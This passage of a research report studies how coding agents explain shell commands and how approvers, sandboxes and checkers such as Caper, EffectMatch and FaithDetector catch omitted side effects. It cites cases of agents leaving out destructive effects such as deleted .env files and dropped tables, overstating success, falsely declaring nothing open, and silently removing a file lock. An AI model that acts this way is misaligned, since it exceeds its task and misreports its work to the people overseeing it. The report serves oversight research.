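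Caper runs an allowed command only once, so it keeps the same changes that the approver assessed. A dry run can't guarantee this. The approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision, about the same as without an effects report. The sandbox added about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one.

*NaSh* (2025) had proposed a similar summary for people. Its natural-language shell would run commands in a sandbox and show the user which files and folders they added, deleted or changed. Caper gives its report to a model, so we can't tell from its results whether people would make better decisions with such a report.

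### Results on two benchmarks

Besides the tasks with safe twins, Wu and colleagues used the 682 shell-only tasks from a broader benchmark, *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026). *SABER* has 716 tasks in which a reasonable request can lead an agent to do harm. In some, someone has planted instructions in the project's files. In others, the agent can choose between a careful command and a needlessly destructive one. In still others, the project contains a warning that the request is unsafe, such as a sign that the database to be reset is in live use.

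They compared Caper with six existing systems, all using the same model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent. Harm occurred in 6.7 per cent of SABER tasks with Caper and in 14.8 to 21.2 per cent with the others. On the 102 dangerous tasks with hidden effects, the figure was 7.8 per cent with Caper and 35.3 to 94.1 per cent with the others. These are some of the results:

| System | Harm on SABER | Harm on hidden-effect tasks | Safe twins blocked |
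|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The comparison with auto mode is a little unfair because the two systems ran in different agent programs. Wu and colleagues therefore also replaced Claude Code's built-in approver with Caper, using the same agent and approver models. Harm fell from 14.8 to 10.0 per cent on SABER and from 62.7 to 6.9 per cent on the hidden-effect tasks. The gain was smaller than in the first comparison on SABER but just as large on the hidden-effect tasks.

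Wu and colleagues also revised SABER's automatic judge after finding false alarms in their own runs. Under the original judge, the harm rate was 9.0 per cent with Caper and 16.0 to 23.4 per cent with the six other systems, so the revision doesn't explain Caper's lead.

Caper's effect on ordinary work is less clear. The agent safely completed 48.6 per cent of SABER tasks with Caper, compared with 57.4 per cent without any approval. Caper blocked at least one command in 78.8 per cent of the tasks, but SABER has no safe twins, so we can't tell how many of these blocks were unnecessary. The low false-block rate comes only from the hidden-effect tasks, where a harmless tool made just the changes the user had requested.

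### Predicted and observed effects

On the hidden-effect tasks, Wu and colleagues also gave the same approver different kinds of evidence:

| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, including the command | 18 of 102 (17.6%) | 63 of 102 (61.8%) |
| Conversation and predicted effects | 4 of 102 (3.9%) | 63 of 102 (61.8%) |
| Conversation and observed effects | 8 of 102 (7.8%) | 1 of 102 (1.0%) |

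Harm occurred in four fewer tasks with predictions than with observations, but each setup attempted each task once, so the difference could easily be chance. The difference in false blocks is far too large to be chance. Observation's main advantage was therefore in showing when a command was harmless.

The approver with predictions blocked every safe twin that used a compiled program, which the predicting model couldn't read. But it also blocked 46.2 per cent of the safe twins that used a single script, where the model could read all the relevant code, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues suggest that a prediction leaves the approver uncertain. A more accurate predictor, or an approver that relied more on its predictions, might do better.

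Reporting a command's observed effects to the approver helped only when the approver judged them well. With a weaker approver model, the report reduced false blocks from 53.9 to 4.9 per cent, but harm rose from 25.5 to 33.3 per cent. That model seems to have used the report mostly as a reason to allow commands.

Surprisingly, the stronger approver did best when it saw only the command and the effects report, without the user's request or the conversation. It left harm in only 1.0 per cent of dangerous tasks and blocked no safe twins. This is probably because none of the requests in the test required damaging a protected file. When a user does want to delete a database, an approver needs to see the request to decide whether the deletion is acceptable.

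### A migration that also drops three tables

In another example, a user asked an agent to run a database migration, an update to how a database is organised, with `make migrate`. The explanation "Run the database migration" was true, but the command also deleted three tables and the data in them. Claude Code's auto mode had allowed the command.

With Caper, the agent read the Makefile but still proposed `make migrate`. In the trial run, the database file shrank from 32 KB to 20 KB. The approver treated this as data loss, noted that there was no backup, and blocked the command. Caper restored the original database and gave the agent the approver's reason. The agent then read the migration script, copied the database to a backup file, and ran only that script. The migration succeeded, and all the tables survived.

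The effects report was also incomplete here. It included the change in file size, but not the fact that the command had dropped tables, or their names. A legitimate migration that removes an obsolete table could shrink the file in the same way, so the approver inferred the loss from fairly weak evidence. A list of tables and row counts before and after the command would have shown what the user could lose.

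Changes to text files are easier to see. In a similar case, a deployment tool overwrote `src/app.js`, and the effects report showed the approver the old line of code beside the comment that replaced it.

### What an effects report leaves out

On SABER, the median trace was 62.5 KB and the median effects report was 0.9 KB. Most of what Caper discards is routine, such as programs loading their libraries or opening the same file again. Caper keeps lasting file changes, connection attempts, visible output and reads of protected files such as `.env`. It includes the changed text only for small text files and removes the values of secrets.

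This selection can also leave out something important. When Wu and colleagues removed the changed text from the reports, harm on the hidden-effect tasks rose from 7.8 to 13.7 per cent. The increase came entirely from tools that overwrote a file, for which harmful outcomes rose from 3 to 10. A report that lists `src/app.js` as modified is true, but the approver can't learn from it that the program's code is gone.

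Unlike a coding agent writing an explanation, Caper chooses what to report by rules that its developers set before they had seen the command. If a report grows too long, Caper first groups the files that a program read by folder, then replaces them with counts, and finally summarises the file changes. It still gives the number of events of each kind that it observed, included and omitted. It also reports whether the command finished, timed out or stopped early.

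Suppose `git clean -fdx` deletes 4,000 compiled files, the `.env` file and the database, and the report has room for only 50 names. The report could state that 4,002 deletions were observed, 50 were included and 3,952 were omitted. A reviewer still wouldn't know whether `.env` was among the omitted files, but would know that the list was partial and could ask for the rest. The explanation "Remove untracked build files" doesn't show that anything was left out. However, the counts cover only the kinds of event that Caper's developers decided to record.

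### Showing the changes after the command has run

YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues developed, also records file changes, but it shows them to the agent that proposed the command. It is a layer over the ordinary file system that holds the agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent gets a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted, and can return to an earlier state. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them.

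If an agent ran `git clean -fdx` under YoloFS, the list would include `.env` and the database, and the real files would still exist. Git would not show either deletion, because it ignores both files. Zhong and colleagues point out that ignored files are often sensitive.

In a test of 11 tasks where a routine command did hidden damage, Claude Code without YoloFS prevented the damage in only one, by asking the user first. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage by itself in eight. In one task, a tool meant to check code style deleted two files. Claude Code considered this unusual for such a tool and restored them.

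In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and deleted the original. The agent mentioned the deletion but treated it as a normal part of deployment. So an agent can have a complete list of changes and still misjudge which ones matter. The user could have rejected these changes before committing them, but no human reviewers took part, so nobody knows how often users would have done so.

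In Wu and colleagues' tests on 102 hidden-effect tasks, the agent undid something in 66 runs, only 3 of which ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36 runs, and 33 of those ended in harm. They conclude that a separate approver should judge the effects before the system keeps them. The agent did often fail to correct its own command, but they assessed the files before any final review by a user, so the 35.3 per cent harm rate for YoloFS includes damage that a user could still have rejected.

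The SABER figure for YoloFS, 21.2 per cent, is slightly higher than the 19.7 per cent without approval, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the fact that nobody can take back a password once an agent has sent it. However, they reproduced only YoloFS's change summaries and its commands for inspecting and undoing changes. The full version can also ask the user before a program reads a sensitive file, which might have prevented some of these leaks.

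### Effects that a trial run misses

A trial run shows what a command did once, in one environment. If its effects depend on the time, chance or the machine, another run may have different effects. Caper avoids part of this problem by keeping the result of the trial instead of running the command again. But an effects report from a container may not apply to the developer's computer. For example, the agent that followed junctions into live files might have done no damage in a container without those junctions.

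Rolling back a container can't undo anything that has already left it, such as an email or a change to a database on another company's server, so Caper turns off the network. It still records each attempted connection, its destination and the files that the same program read beforehand. For `npm publish`, the report could show that npm read `.env` and then tried to contact the registry, which should be enough for an approver to refuse. It wouldn't prove that the upload included the contents of `.env`, because Caper records only that the same program did both things in that order.

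Commands that download packages fail if the trial has no network access. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing connections to package registries, since a rollback also removes whatever the command downloaded. For other services, they suggest a stand-in that records each request and returns a placeholder. *ShellVis* (2026), which describes a tool for trying out shell scripts in a sandbox, similarly proposes letting the user type in the remote computer's likely response. A system administrator who took part in the research had asked for something like this, so that a script could continue as if a risky step had worked. The later steps would depend on the user's guess, so the effects report would need to mark them as simulated.

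## Whether complete explanations can be required

An effects report can expose an omission, but only after someone has run the command in a sandbox. It would be simpler to require the agent to write a complete explanation. Developers can try to do this with general rules of conduct, with instructions and forms, or with a declaration that a program enforces. These approaches differ mainly in what happens when the agent still leaves out an effect.

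### Rules of conduct for models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the section "Control and communicate side effects", OpenAI asks models to minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones. The examples include deleting files on a user's computer, making web requests that contain sensitive data, and expanding permissions, so they cover all three kinds of dangerous effect.

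Most of the duty to tell the user about side effects is in another section, "Do not lie", where OpenAI defines lying by omission as deliberately withholding information that would "materially change the user's understanding of the truth". OpenAI also expects a "legible accounting" of actual and potential side effects, particularly those that the request doesn't clearly imply. By this standard, "Remove untracked build files" is a poor explanation of `git clean -fdx` in a folder with a `.env` file, because a request to remove build files doesn't imply losing the passwords stored in that file.

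OpenAI expects such warnings before the model acts. In one of its examples, a user asks for help unsubscribing from newsletters and deleting old promotional emails. In the approved reply, the model warns that mistakes could be hard to undo, and offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. In the disapproved reply, it starts deleting straight away.

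Nobody can override the duty to limit side effects, but explicit instructions from OpenAI, an application's developer or the user can override the duty to be forthright. A developer who asks for a description of 5–10 words, as opencode's developer does, hasn't explicitly told the model to hide anything. The model may still treat the word limit as permission to give only the command's purpose.

OpenAI added the *Model Spec*'s section on side effects in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The company has revised the document twice since the October 2025 version, in December 2025 and August 2026, without announcing a change to that section.

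Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contains the more general aim that Claude should avoid "actions that are unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". A deliberately selective explanation would presumably be deceptive even if every word were true. But a rule against deception doesn't cover an agent that omits a side effect because it never opened the Makefile. OpenAI's rule goes a little further, because a model can't describe potential side effects without considering what it hasn't checked.

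If a model breaks either company's rules, the command can still run. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the *Model Spec*. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents a set of tests that measure how well models follow the spec. Such tests may improve later models, but they don't protect a user's `.env` file from a command run today.

### Asking the model to be honest

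A developer can also put the requirement in the prompt. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried the sentence "Be honest in your response." They had models write reports from logs of agents' work. Each log contained a flaw that undermined an otherwise successful account. Rocchia (2026) reports in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* that the sentence substantially increased disclosure in most of the eight scenarios.

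It worked less well in a scenario where an agent runs one query and then a broader one. The tool accepts the broader query but never returns a result, and the log ends with the user asking a question that only that result could answer. For example, the first query might count failed orders in one region, and the user might ask about all regions. A faithful report would state that the answer isn't available yet.

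OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did this, with or without the honesty sentence. Without the sentence, 59 per cent of its reports did not mention the missing result, and the other 41 per cent mentioned it but still answered from the old data. With the sentence, 98 per cent mentioned it, so almost every reader would have had some warning.

When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 directly whether any tool call had left data missing, it found the gap in every log they used for this test. So the model could identify the problem, but often left it out when nobody asked. This suggests that a specific question, such as "Which files will this command delete?", might work better than a general appeal to honesty. But these logs already contained the evidence, and a model doesn't always have evidence of what a command will do.

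### A separate field for what is missing

Rocchia tested a more specific request, for a structured record with a place for unresolved matters. He published the design and analysis plan in a public code repository before collecting the model's answers. He used 100 artificial logs in which a query went unanswered, and paired each with a version in which the query returned. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, received every log in four ways: alone, with the honesty sentence, with a request for a short record, and with a request for a longer one.

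The short record contained only a list of findings. The longer one also had a section where the model had to list open items or state that there were none. In both cases, the model wrote the record right after its ordinary answer.

A second model, acting as a judge, found that 29 of the 100 longer records and 5 of the short ones reported the missing result. A repeat two days later gave 30 and 6. The judge found no record that reported a gap when the query had returned. The longer form clearly helped, but it also had many other fields and was about nine times as long, so the extra section may not account for all of the improvement.

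More worryingly, in 71 of the 100 longer records (70 in the repeat), the model declared that nothing remained open while the query was still unanswered. All these records were correctly formatted, so software that checked only whether the model had filled in the form would accept them. The model made the same declaration in 99 of the 100 records where it was true. If the two kinds of record were equally common, the declaration would be wrong about 42 per cent of the time.

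The judge also sorted the answers that came before the records:

| Added to the log | Gap omitted | Gap mentioned, but old data used | Report that the question can't be answered yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73 | 25 | 2 |
| "Be honest in your response." | 9 | 83 | 8 |
| Request for short record | 78 | 18 | 4 |
| Request for longer record | 70 | 26 | 4 |

In the second run, 30 of the longer records disclosed the gap, and all 30 accompanied answers that also mentioned it. None of the 70 answers that omitted the gap came with a record that disclosed it. The records matched the answers, so they gave the reader no additional warning. Rocchia offers several possible reasons, including that the model copied what it had just written. A record written later, or by another model, might do better.

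The last column of the table is unreliable. The judge and a human rater agreed on only 11 of 15 answers that the judge had placed there, below the 80 per cent agreement that Rocchia had required in advance. He therefore draws no conclusion about whether the honesty sentence or the longer record produced more such reports. The distinction between omitting and mentioning the gap was much more reliable, with agreement on 46 of 48 answers.

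Rocchia declares a conflict of interest because he developed disensor, the tool whose record format he tested. He was also the only human rater. The main finding is unfavorable to the tool, so bias in its favor is less of a worry, but the study covers only one model and one scenario.

The result suggests that adding a line for "files this command will delete" to an approval prompt would not be enough. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that an empty section can make a reviewer suspicious, but a model that writes "none" without checking removes that clue. Rocchia recommends checking that answer against something observable, or marking it as the model's own claim. For `git clean -fdx`, a dry run would show that "none" was false.

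### Labels attached to tools

In the Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting agents to outside tools, a tool's developer can attach labels that describe its effects. On its blog, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project lists four of them, with the values that apply if the developer sets nothing:

| Label | What "true" means | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
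| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite something | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside systems | True |

By default, an unlabelled tool counts as one that may destroy data and contact outside systems, so forgetting the labels may cause unnecessary prompts but doesn't make the tool look safe.

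These defaults don't help when a label is wrong. All four labels are hints, and client programs, which connect agents to the tools, must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. *Class ToolAnnotations*, the Model Context Protocol's documentation for C# developers, contains an even firmer rule that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on labels from an untrusted server.

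The specification for the protocol, which Anthropic created, also requires a user's explicit consent before a client calls any tool. Users should understand what the tool does before they agree, but the descriptions that would help them may be as untrustworthy as the labels. Even an honest developer can miss a side effect, and Shi and colleagues found tools with undeclared ones.

Labels also suit narrow tools better than a shell. One shell tool runs both `ls` and `git clean -fdx`, so its only safe label is "destructive", which doesn't help a reviewer tell the two commands apart. An interest group for Anthropic's protocol is considering whether to support labels set at run time, which could differ from one command to the next. Someone would still have to work out the right label for each.

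### "And nothing else changes"

Software engineers faced a similar problem with program specifications long before coding agents existed. A specification usually describes what must be true when a procedure finishes. If it requires only that the `build` folder be empty, a procedure that empties `build` and also deletes the database still meets the specification.

Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter examined this problem in a 1993 paper titled *…And Nothing Else Changes*. The remedy is a frame condition, which limits a procedure's changes to a stated list and requires everything else to stay the same. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, programmers write it as a `modifies` clause:

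```
method Clean(build: Folder, secrets: Folder)
  modifies build
  ensures build.files == {}
```

The `ensures` line describes the result, an empty build folder. The `modifies` line names the only existing object that the method may change. If the code also empties `secrets`, the verifier rejects the program before anyone runs it. Without a `modifies` line, the method is not allowed to change any existing object, so forgetting to declare an effect causes an error.

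If D is the set of declared changes and A the set of actual changes, the frame condition is:

> A ⊆ D

This means the declaration must include every actual change. Material effects are a subset of A, so the declaration must include them too, and its recall is 1. Nobody has to decide which effects are material before checking the declaration, but checking requires knowing A. Dafny's verifier reasons about A from the code, which is rarely possible for a shell command that starts several compiled programs.

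### Checking the outcome before accepting it

Instead of proving what an operation will do, software can run it, record the changes and decide whether to keep them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, present a system called EffectMatch that does this for databases and online services. With a database, it works as follows:

1. The application prepares a manifest that lists the objects concerned, the permitted changes, and the state that must remain unchanged. The user or the application's policy confirms it.
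2. EffectMatch checks that it can either observe or block every route by which the operation could make a lasting change. If it can't account for a route, it doesn't run the operation.
3. It runs the operation in a database transaction, which it can still cancel, and records the changes.
4. It compares the changes with the manifest. If they match, it makes them permanent. Otherwise, it cancels the transaction and blocks any later steps that depend on it.

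In the researchers' main example, the application approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The database also has a trigger, code that runs automatically when data changes, which inserts a notification. The database reports success, and the explanation "Mark invoice 4711 as paid" would be true. EffectMatch finds the undeclared notification and cancels both changes.

EffectMatch is stricter than a frame condition because it requires A = D. The check fails if the manifest omits the notification or includes one that the database never inserts, so precision and recall must both be 1. If EffectMatch can't establish that it has observed all the relevant changes, it classifies the outcome as indeterminate rather than successful.

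Zhang and colleagues don't let the agent derive the approved changes from its own command or report the actual changes, because the check would then amount to "self-attestation". An agent could perhaps draft a manifest, provided someone else confirmed it and a separate program recorded the outcome.

### What EffectMatch caught

Before running anything, Zhang and colleagues worked out the correct changes for 3 database tasks and 12 business tasks, such as cancelling orders and changing travel bookings. They then introduced faults, including hidden extra changes, missing changes and altered values. EffectMatch rejected all 27 incorrect outcomes in the database tasks and all 117 in the business tasks, and accepted all 45 runs without a fault.

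In the database tasks, a rule system that checked only the submitted commands accepted all 27 incorrect outcomes, because triggers caused the faults and the commands looked the same. In the business tasks, a system that cancelled work whenever a tool reported an error accepted all 117 incorrect outcomes, because a wrong result doesn't always produce an error message.

A further test shows why checking whether the agent achieved its goal isn't enough. The researchers modified four assistant tasks by adding a reminder that the user had not requested, and ran each task three times. All 12 runs passed the benchmark's own tests, which checked for the requested result, but EffectMatch rejected all of them.

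Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol 38 pairs of cases that looked identical before execution, although one case in each pair had a hidden effect. The model allowed 8 pairs and withheld approval from the other 30, so it stopped 30 harmful cases but also 30 harmless ones. Checking the outcomes after execution correctly distinguished the two cases in all 38 pairs.

These perfect scores are less surprising because the researchers introduced the faults themselves, in places that EffectMatch was observing, and a computer can easily compare two complete lists. They also tested live agents on six of the business tasks, but all 108 runs produced the right changes, so there were no natural mistakes to catch. EffectMatch at first failed to save 3 of the 54 correct results it handled, and the researchers fixed this by changing how it detected the end of a run.

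The checks run quickly. On 18 locally simulated tasks, EffectMatch typically added about a millisecond. Verifying that nothing could bypass its observation of a PostgreSQL database added about 15 milliseconds. Preparing a correct manifest for each new kind of task is probably the greater burden.

Some online services don't offer transactions that can be cancelled. In a test with GitHub, EffectMatch could read an issue's fields after changing them and stop later steps if the title was wrong, but by then the change had already happened. The same limit would apply to `npm publish`, because blocking the next step doesn't withdraw the published files.

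### An undeclared deletion

Zhang and colleagues did not test shell commands, but the method could in principle work for `git clean -fdx`. Take the example project again, with its `build` folder, `.env` file and local database, here called `dev.db`. A sandbox records every deletion in the project, and the agent has to submit a declaration with its command:

> **May delete:** everything in `build/`
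>
> **Must stay unchanged:** everything else in the project

The sandbox runs the command on a copy of the project and records that Git deleted all three items. The checker then removes the declared changes from this list:

> A − D = {deletion of `.env`, deletion of `dev.db`}

Two undeclared deletions remain, so the check fails and the original files stay where they are. The checker catches these deletions even if it doesn't recognise `.env` as a file of passwords and the reviewer doesn't think of ignored files. Without its second line, the declaration would be no stricter than "Remove untracked build files".

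The agent can now change the command or the declaration:

| Permitted deletions | Command | Undeclared deletions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `build/` | `git clean -fdx` | `.env`, `dev.db` | Fails |
| `build/` | `git clean -fx build/` | None | Passes |
| `build/`, `.env`, `dev.db` | `git clean -fdx` | None | Passes if the reviewer accepts the losses |
| Any file in the project | `git clean -fdx` | None | Passes, but tells the reviewer little |

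In the third row, the agent must tell the reviewer exactly what the original explanation left out. This gives a model trying to make its command succeed a reason to disclose the deletion. With an ordinary explanation, disclosing it can only make approval less likely.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* makes a partly similar recommendation, that an agent and its user should agree on a scope of autonomy, including acceptable side effects, and record it in a form that software can check and enforce. The sample record has fields for permitted tools, time, cost, restrictions on tools and free text, but no separate field for data that must be preserved. A user could add "don't touch the database" as free text, but that would be harder for a program to enforce than a list of paths.

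### Broad declarations

The obvious way around the rule is to make a broad declaration, as in the fourth row of the table. "May delete any file in the project" satisfies the frame condition for almost every command that works inside the project folder. In Dafny, a broad declaration can make later proofs fail, because code that calls the method can no longer rely on the objects the declaration covers staying the same. In an approval prompt, a broad declaration has no such drawback unless reviewers or a policy reject it.

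EffectMatch's stricter rule would help, since it would also reject explanations that declare deletions that don't happen. But an agent can't reasonably predict the name of every temporary file that a build will create. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by fixing the unit of comparison in advance. For some operations, EffectMatch counts the changes to each database table, while for others it compares individual values. Counts are easier to declare but can miss errors. If the application approves one change to the invoice table and the database marks the wrong invoice as paid, the count is still correct.

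For files, one could treat the `build` folder as a single item and require separate entries for anything the project can't regenerate. Someone who knows the project would have to make that division, though probably only once rather than for every command.

### Long declarations

A complete declaration may be so long that nobody reads it, which would make reviewer fatigue worse. In a project with 4,000 compiled files, a full list of what `git clean -fdx` would delete would bury the `.env` file and the database. In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI advises models to summarise the key points first and offer more detail on request. It also warns that asking for confirmation of trivial actions could train users to confirm everything automatically.

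The reply is to require the agent to report only material effects to a person, while a program checks the full list. The reviewer would see three entries (the build folder, `.env` and the database), and the program would compare them with all 4,002 deletions. This works well for deletions that can be grouped by folder.

The checker also needs a rule for which changes are too trivial to declare. Otherwise, a test run would fail the check for creating an undeclared cache folder. A developer could exempt such folders, but the exemption would cover everything in them. If someone moved the only copy of a report into an exempt temporary folder, a command could delete it without failing the check.

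### Effects nobody can know beforehand

An agent cannot declare all of a command's effects when some depend on other people, such as the owner of a web address that redirects elsewhere. But a rule can still require the agent to mark those effects as unknown.

Rocchia's results suggest that models won't reliably report side effects just because a form has a field for them. A safer form would treat an empty field as "unknown", much as the Model Context Protocol treats an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive. It would accept "none" only if the agent named a check that software could repeat, such as a dry run.

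Labeling an effect "unknown" also needs to have a consequence, because an agent could otherwise write it beside every command until reviewers stopped paying attention. The system could withhold automatic approval, as LM Studio's Bionic does, or require a trial run, which would replace many unknown effects with recorded ones.

When a trial run can't show all of a command's effects, as with `npm publish`, the agent can state both what it has checked and what it can't know: "Publish 14 files, including `.env`, to the public registry; we can't recall copies that others download."

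## How to test an explanation for completeness

Checking whether each claim in an agent's explanation is true can't reveal omissions. "Remove untracked build files" passes this test whether or not `git clean -fdx` also deletes the `.env` file and the database. Deleting a claim from an explanation that passes can never make it fail, because the remaining claims are still true. A model rewarded for passing could therefore improve its score by writing less.

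### A detector for false claims

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, by Yang, He and colleagues, presents a claim-by-claim checker for work reports. The researchers started from 1,221 passages that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. This left 395 separate claims, and for 339 of them the session records showed what had gone wrong:

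| Problem | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent counted 14 pending to-do files when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent claimed that a tool prints no completion message in a dry run, but it does |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for an older version |

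Some claims had more than one problem, so the counts add up to more than 339. In a separate sample of 435 work reports, the researchers found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.24 per cent).

They then built FaithDetector using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the patterns in the table. Given a complete work report and the session record up to that point, it picks out the checkable claims, compares each with the record, and gives a verdict with its evidence. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the report and the record but asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

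On 2,356 claims, FaithDetector found 86.98 per cent of the unfaithful ones, and 90.93 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With the simple question, the model found 59.71 per cent, and 78.75 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may share errors with the detector, so its true accuracy could be lower. They call the share of unfaithful claims found "recall", but it does not measure the share of a command's effects that the agent reported.

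FaithDetector checks only the claims an agent makes, so even a perfect version would miss any effect the agent never mentioned. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes such an omission. During a large code change, an agent found that a file was locked, removed the lock and then wrote to the file. Its final report did not mention removing the lock, so the developer could not tell from the report which files were still locked.

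The researchers' sample has the same gap because they included only claims that a user had challenged. A deletion that no one had noticed or reported could not appear in the table.

Asking the detector to also look for effects the explanation omits would help only when those effects appear in the record. `git clean` normally prints the names of the files it removes, but a deployment script that overwrites `src/app.js` may print nothing. When an agent explains a command before running it, there is no output to check.

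Yang and colleagues recognise that rewarding only the absence of false claims encourages reports to leave things out. They suggest scoring three reports on the same work: one that overstates it, one that describes it accurately and one that hedges too much. In one of their cases, an agent claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places but had missed a chart button. Withdrawing the whole claim would correct the error, but the user would lose true information about the other places. To penalise that loss, a scorer needs a list of what the report should have contained.

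### Checking app descriptions against app behaviour

Researchers had such a list for phone apps more than a decade ago. Android developers had to declare the permissions an app needed, such as access to the microphone. In *WHYPER*, Pandita, Xiao and colleagues (2013) compared these permissions with the app's description in the store. They used Android's developer documentation to list the data or devices each permission covers and what an app can do with them. Their program then analysed the grammar of each sentence in the description, looking for one that explained why the app needed the permission. If it found none, it could warn the user.

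The researchers tested WHYPER on 581 apps and three permissions: address book, calendar and microphone. They read 9,953 sentences and judged that 763 explained a permission. WHYPER selected 751 sentences, of which 622 were correct, giving a precision of 82.8 per cent and a recall of 81.5 per cent. These figures measure how well WHYPER recognised explanations, not how many permissions developers left unexplained.

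A keyword search had about the same recall as WHYPER but far more false matches. For the address book, it selected 265 irrelevant sentences, including one that began "contact me if there is a bad translation", while WHYPER selected 18. But WHYPER also made mistakes that would hide an omission. It accepted "You can now turn recordings into ringtones" as a reason to use the microphone. Making a ringtone from an existing recording doesn't require a microphone, so an app with no better explanation would get no warning.

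*Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* (Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues, 2014) describes CHABADA, a system that sorted 22,521 apps into 32 groups with similar descriptions. Within each group, it looked for apps that used sensitive functions of the phone in unusual ways, rather than for an explanation of each permission. Apps in the travel group typically used the phone's location, but one of them, a guide to London restaurants, also read the user's phone number and account details and sent them to an advertising service. Its description did not mention this.

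The researchers examined the five most unusual apps in each group, 160 in all. One researcher judged 42 (26 per cent) malicious and another 20 (13 per cent) dubious, because they did things that their descriptions didn't explain, and judged the other 98 benign. A second assessor might have classified some apps differently. In a separate test with known malicious apps, CHABADA flagged 56 per cent of them and 16 per cent of benign apps.

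CHABADA flagged two benign poker games as unusual because, unlike many apps in their group, they did not collect sensitive data. A checker for shell commands could collect all the commands that agents explain as "Run the tests" and flag those that delete files outside the test folder. But if most of the commands did this, the checker would likewise treat the deletion as normal and might flag the careful ones instead.

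Comparing a description with a list from another source is the idea that carries over best to shell commands, but an equivalent list is harder to find. Shell commands don't come with declared permissions, and even a permission describes behaviour only coarsely. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that a voice-notes app could use its well-explained microphone permission to eavesdrop. They also expected their method to work badly for internet access, because almost every app uses it and few developers explain why. An agent may likewise leave out the fact that installing a package contacts a server.

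An app's description has to suit every user, while the effects of `git clean -fdx` depend on the folder it runs in. The list of effects used to test an explanation therefore has to come from running the command in that folder or a faithful copy of it. *Towards Automatic Generation of Security-Centric Descriptions for Android Apps* (2015) generated app descriptions from an analysis of the program, much as a sandbox can produce a report of a command's effects.

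### Two recent benchmarks that come close

No benchmark published in 2025 or 2026 appears to score command explanations for omitted effects, but two from 2026 contain useful parts of such a test.

Each of the 150 ordinary coding tasks in *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has one program that checks whether the agent did the job and another that checks for a particular kind of harmful side effect. In one task, the agent has to append `file2.txt` to `file1.txt`, and running its script again must not append the same text twice. One agent met this requirement by emptying `file2.txt`. The explanation "Merge the second file into the first" would be true but would leave out the emptying of `file2.txt`, which the harm test would reveal.

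The agents in the study completed 95 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 37 per cent without the designated harm. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because Chen and colleagues adjusted each task until it led a weaker agent to do harm. Each harm test also checks for only one kind of damage, so a completeness test would need a fuller record. The researchers did not score what the agents wrote about their work.

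In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored agents' reports for missing information, though the agents wrote these reports during and after the work. The researchers extracted facts from the records of 37 coding tasks and turned them into 4,799 questions. A model answered the questions twice, once from the agent's reports and once from the full record. It scored 52.0 per cent with the reports and 92.7 per cent with the record.

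Two people examined a sample of 195 facts behind this gap. They attributed most of the gap (55 or 59 per cent, depending on the annotator) to facts that the agent had mentioned without enough detail to answer the question. In one case, the agent reported a test with a fake database program but didn't say that it had written two scripts or what each one did.

Xu and colleagues also tested additions to reports of this kind. Mentioning the missing fact alone made no detectable difference, but adding supporting evidence raised scores by 18.9 percentage points compared with the mention alone. This gain was close to a best case because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the evidence. Still, the result is a good reason not to give an explanation full credit for a phrase like "and other ignored files" if the reader can't tell from it that the command will delete the database.

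### A direct test

The tests and calculations in the rest of this section are this report's own proposals, and nobody appears to have carried them out. The direct test has five steps:

1. Choose commands and prepare projects in which their effects are known. The set should cover destructive, exfiltrating and permission-changing effects, and include effects that come from the command text, from the project's code and from the state of the machine. This takes time. *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (2025) has only 600 test cases because each command needed an environment that someone had configured by hand.
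2. Give a coding agent an ordinary task in each project, with the product's usual instructions and description field. Save the explanation before the command runs, together with everything the agent has read. Don't ask the agent to mention side effects, except in a separate comparison. If it proposes a safer command, count that result separately.
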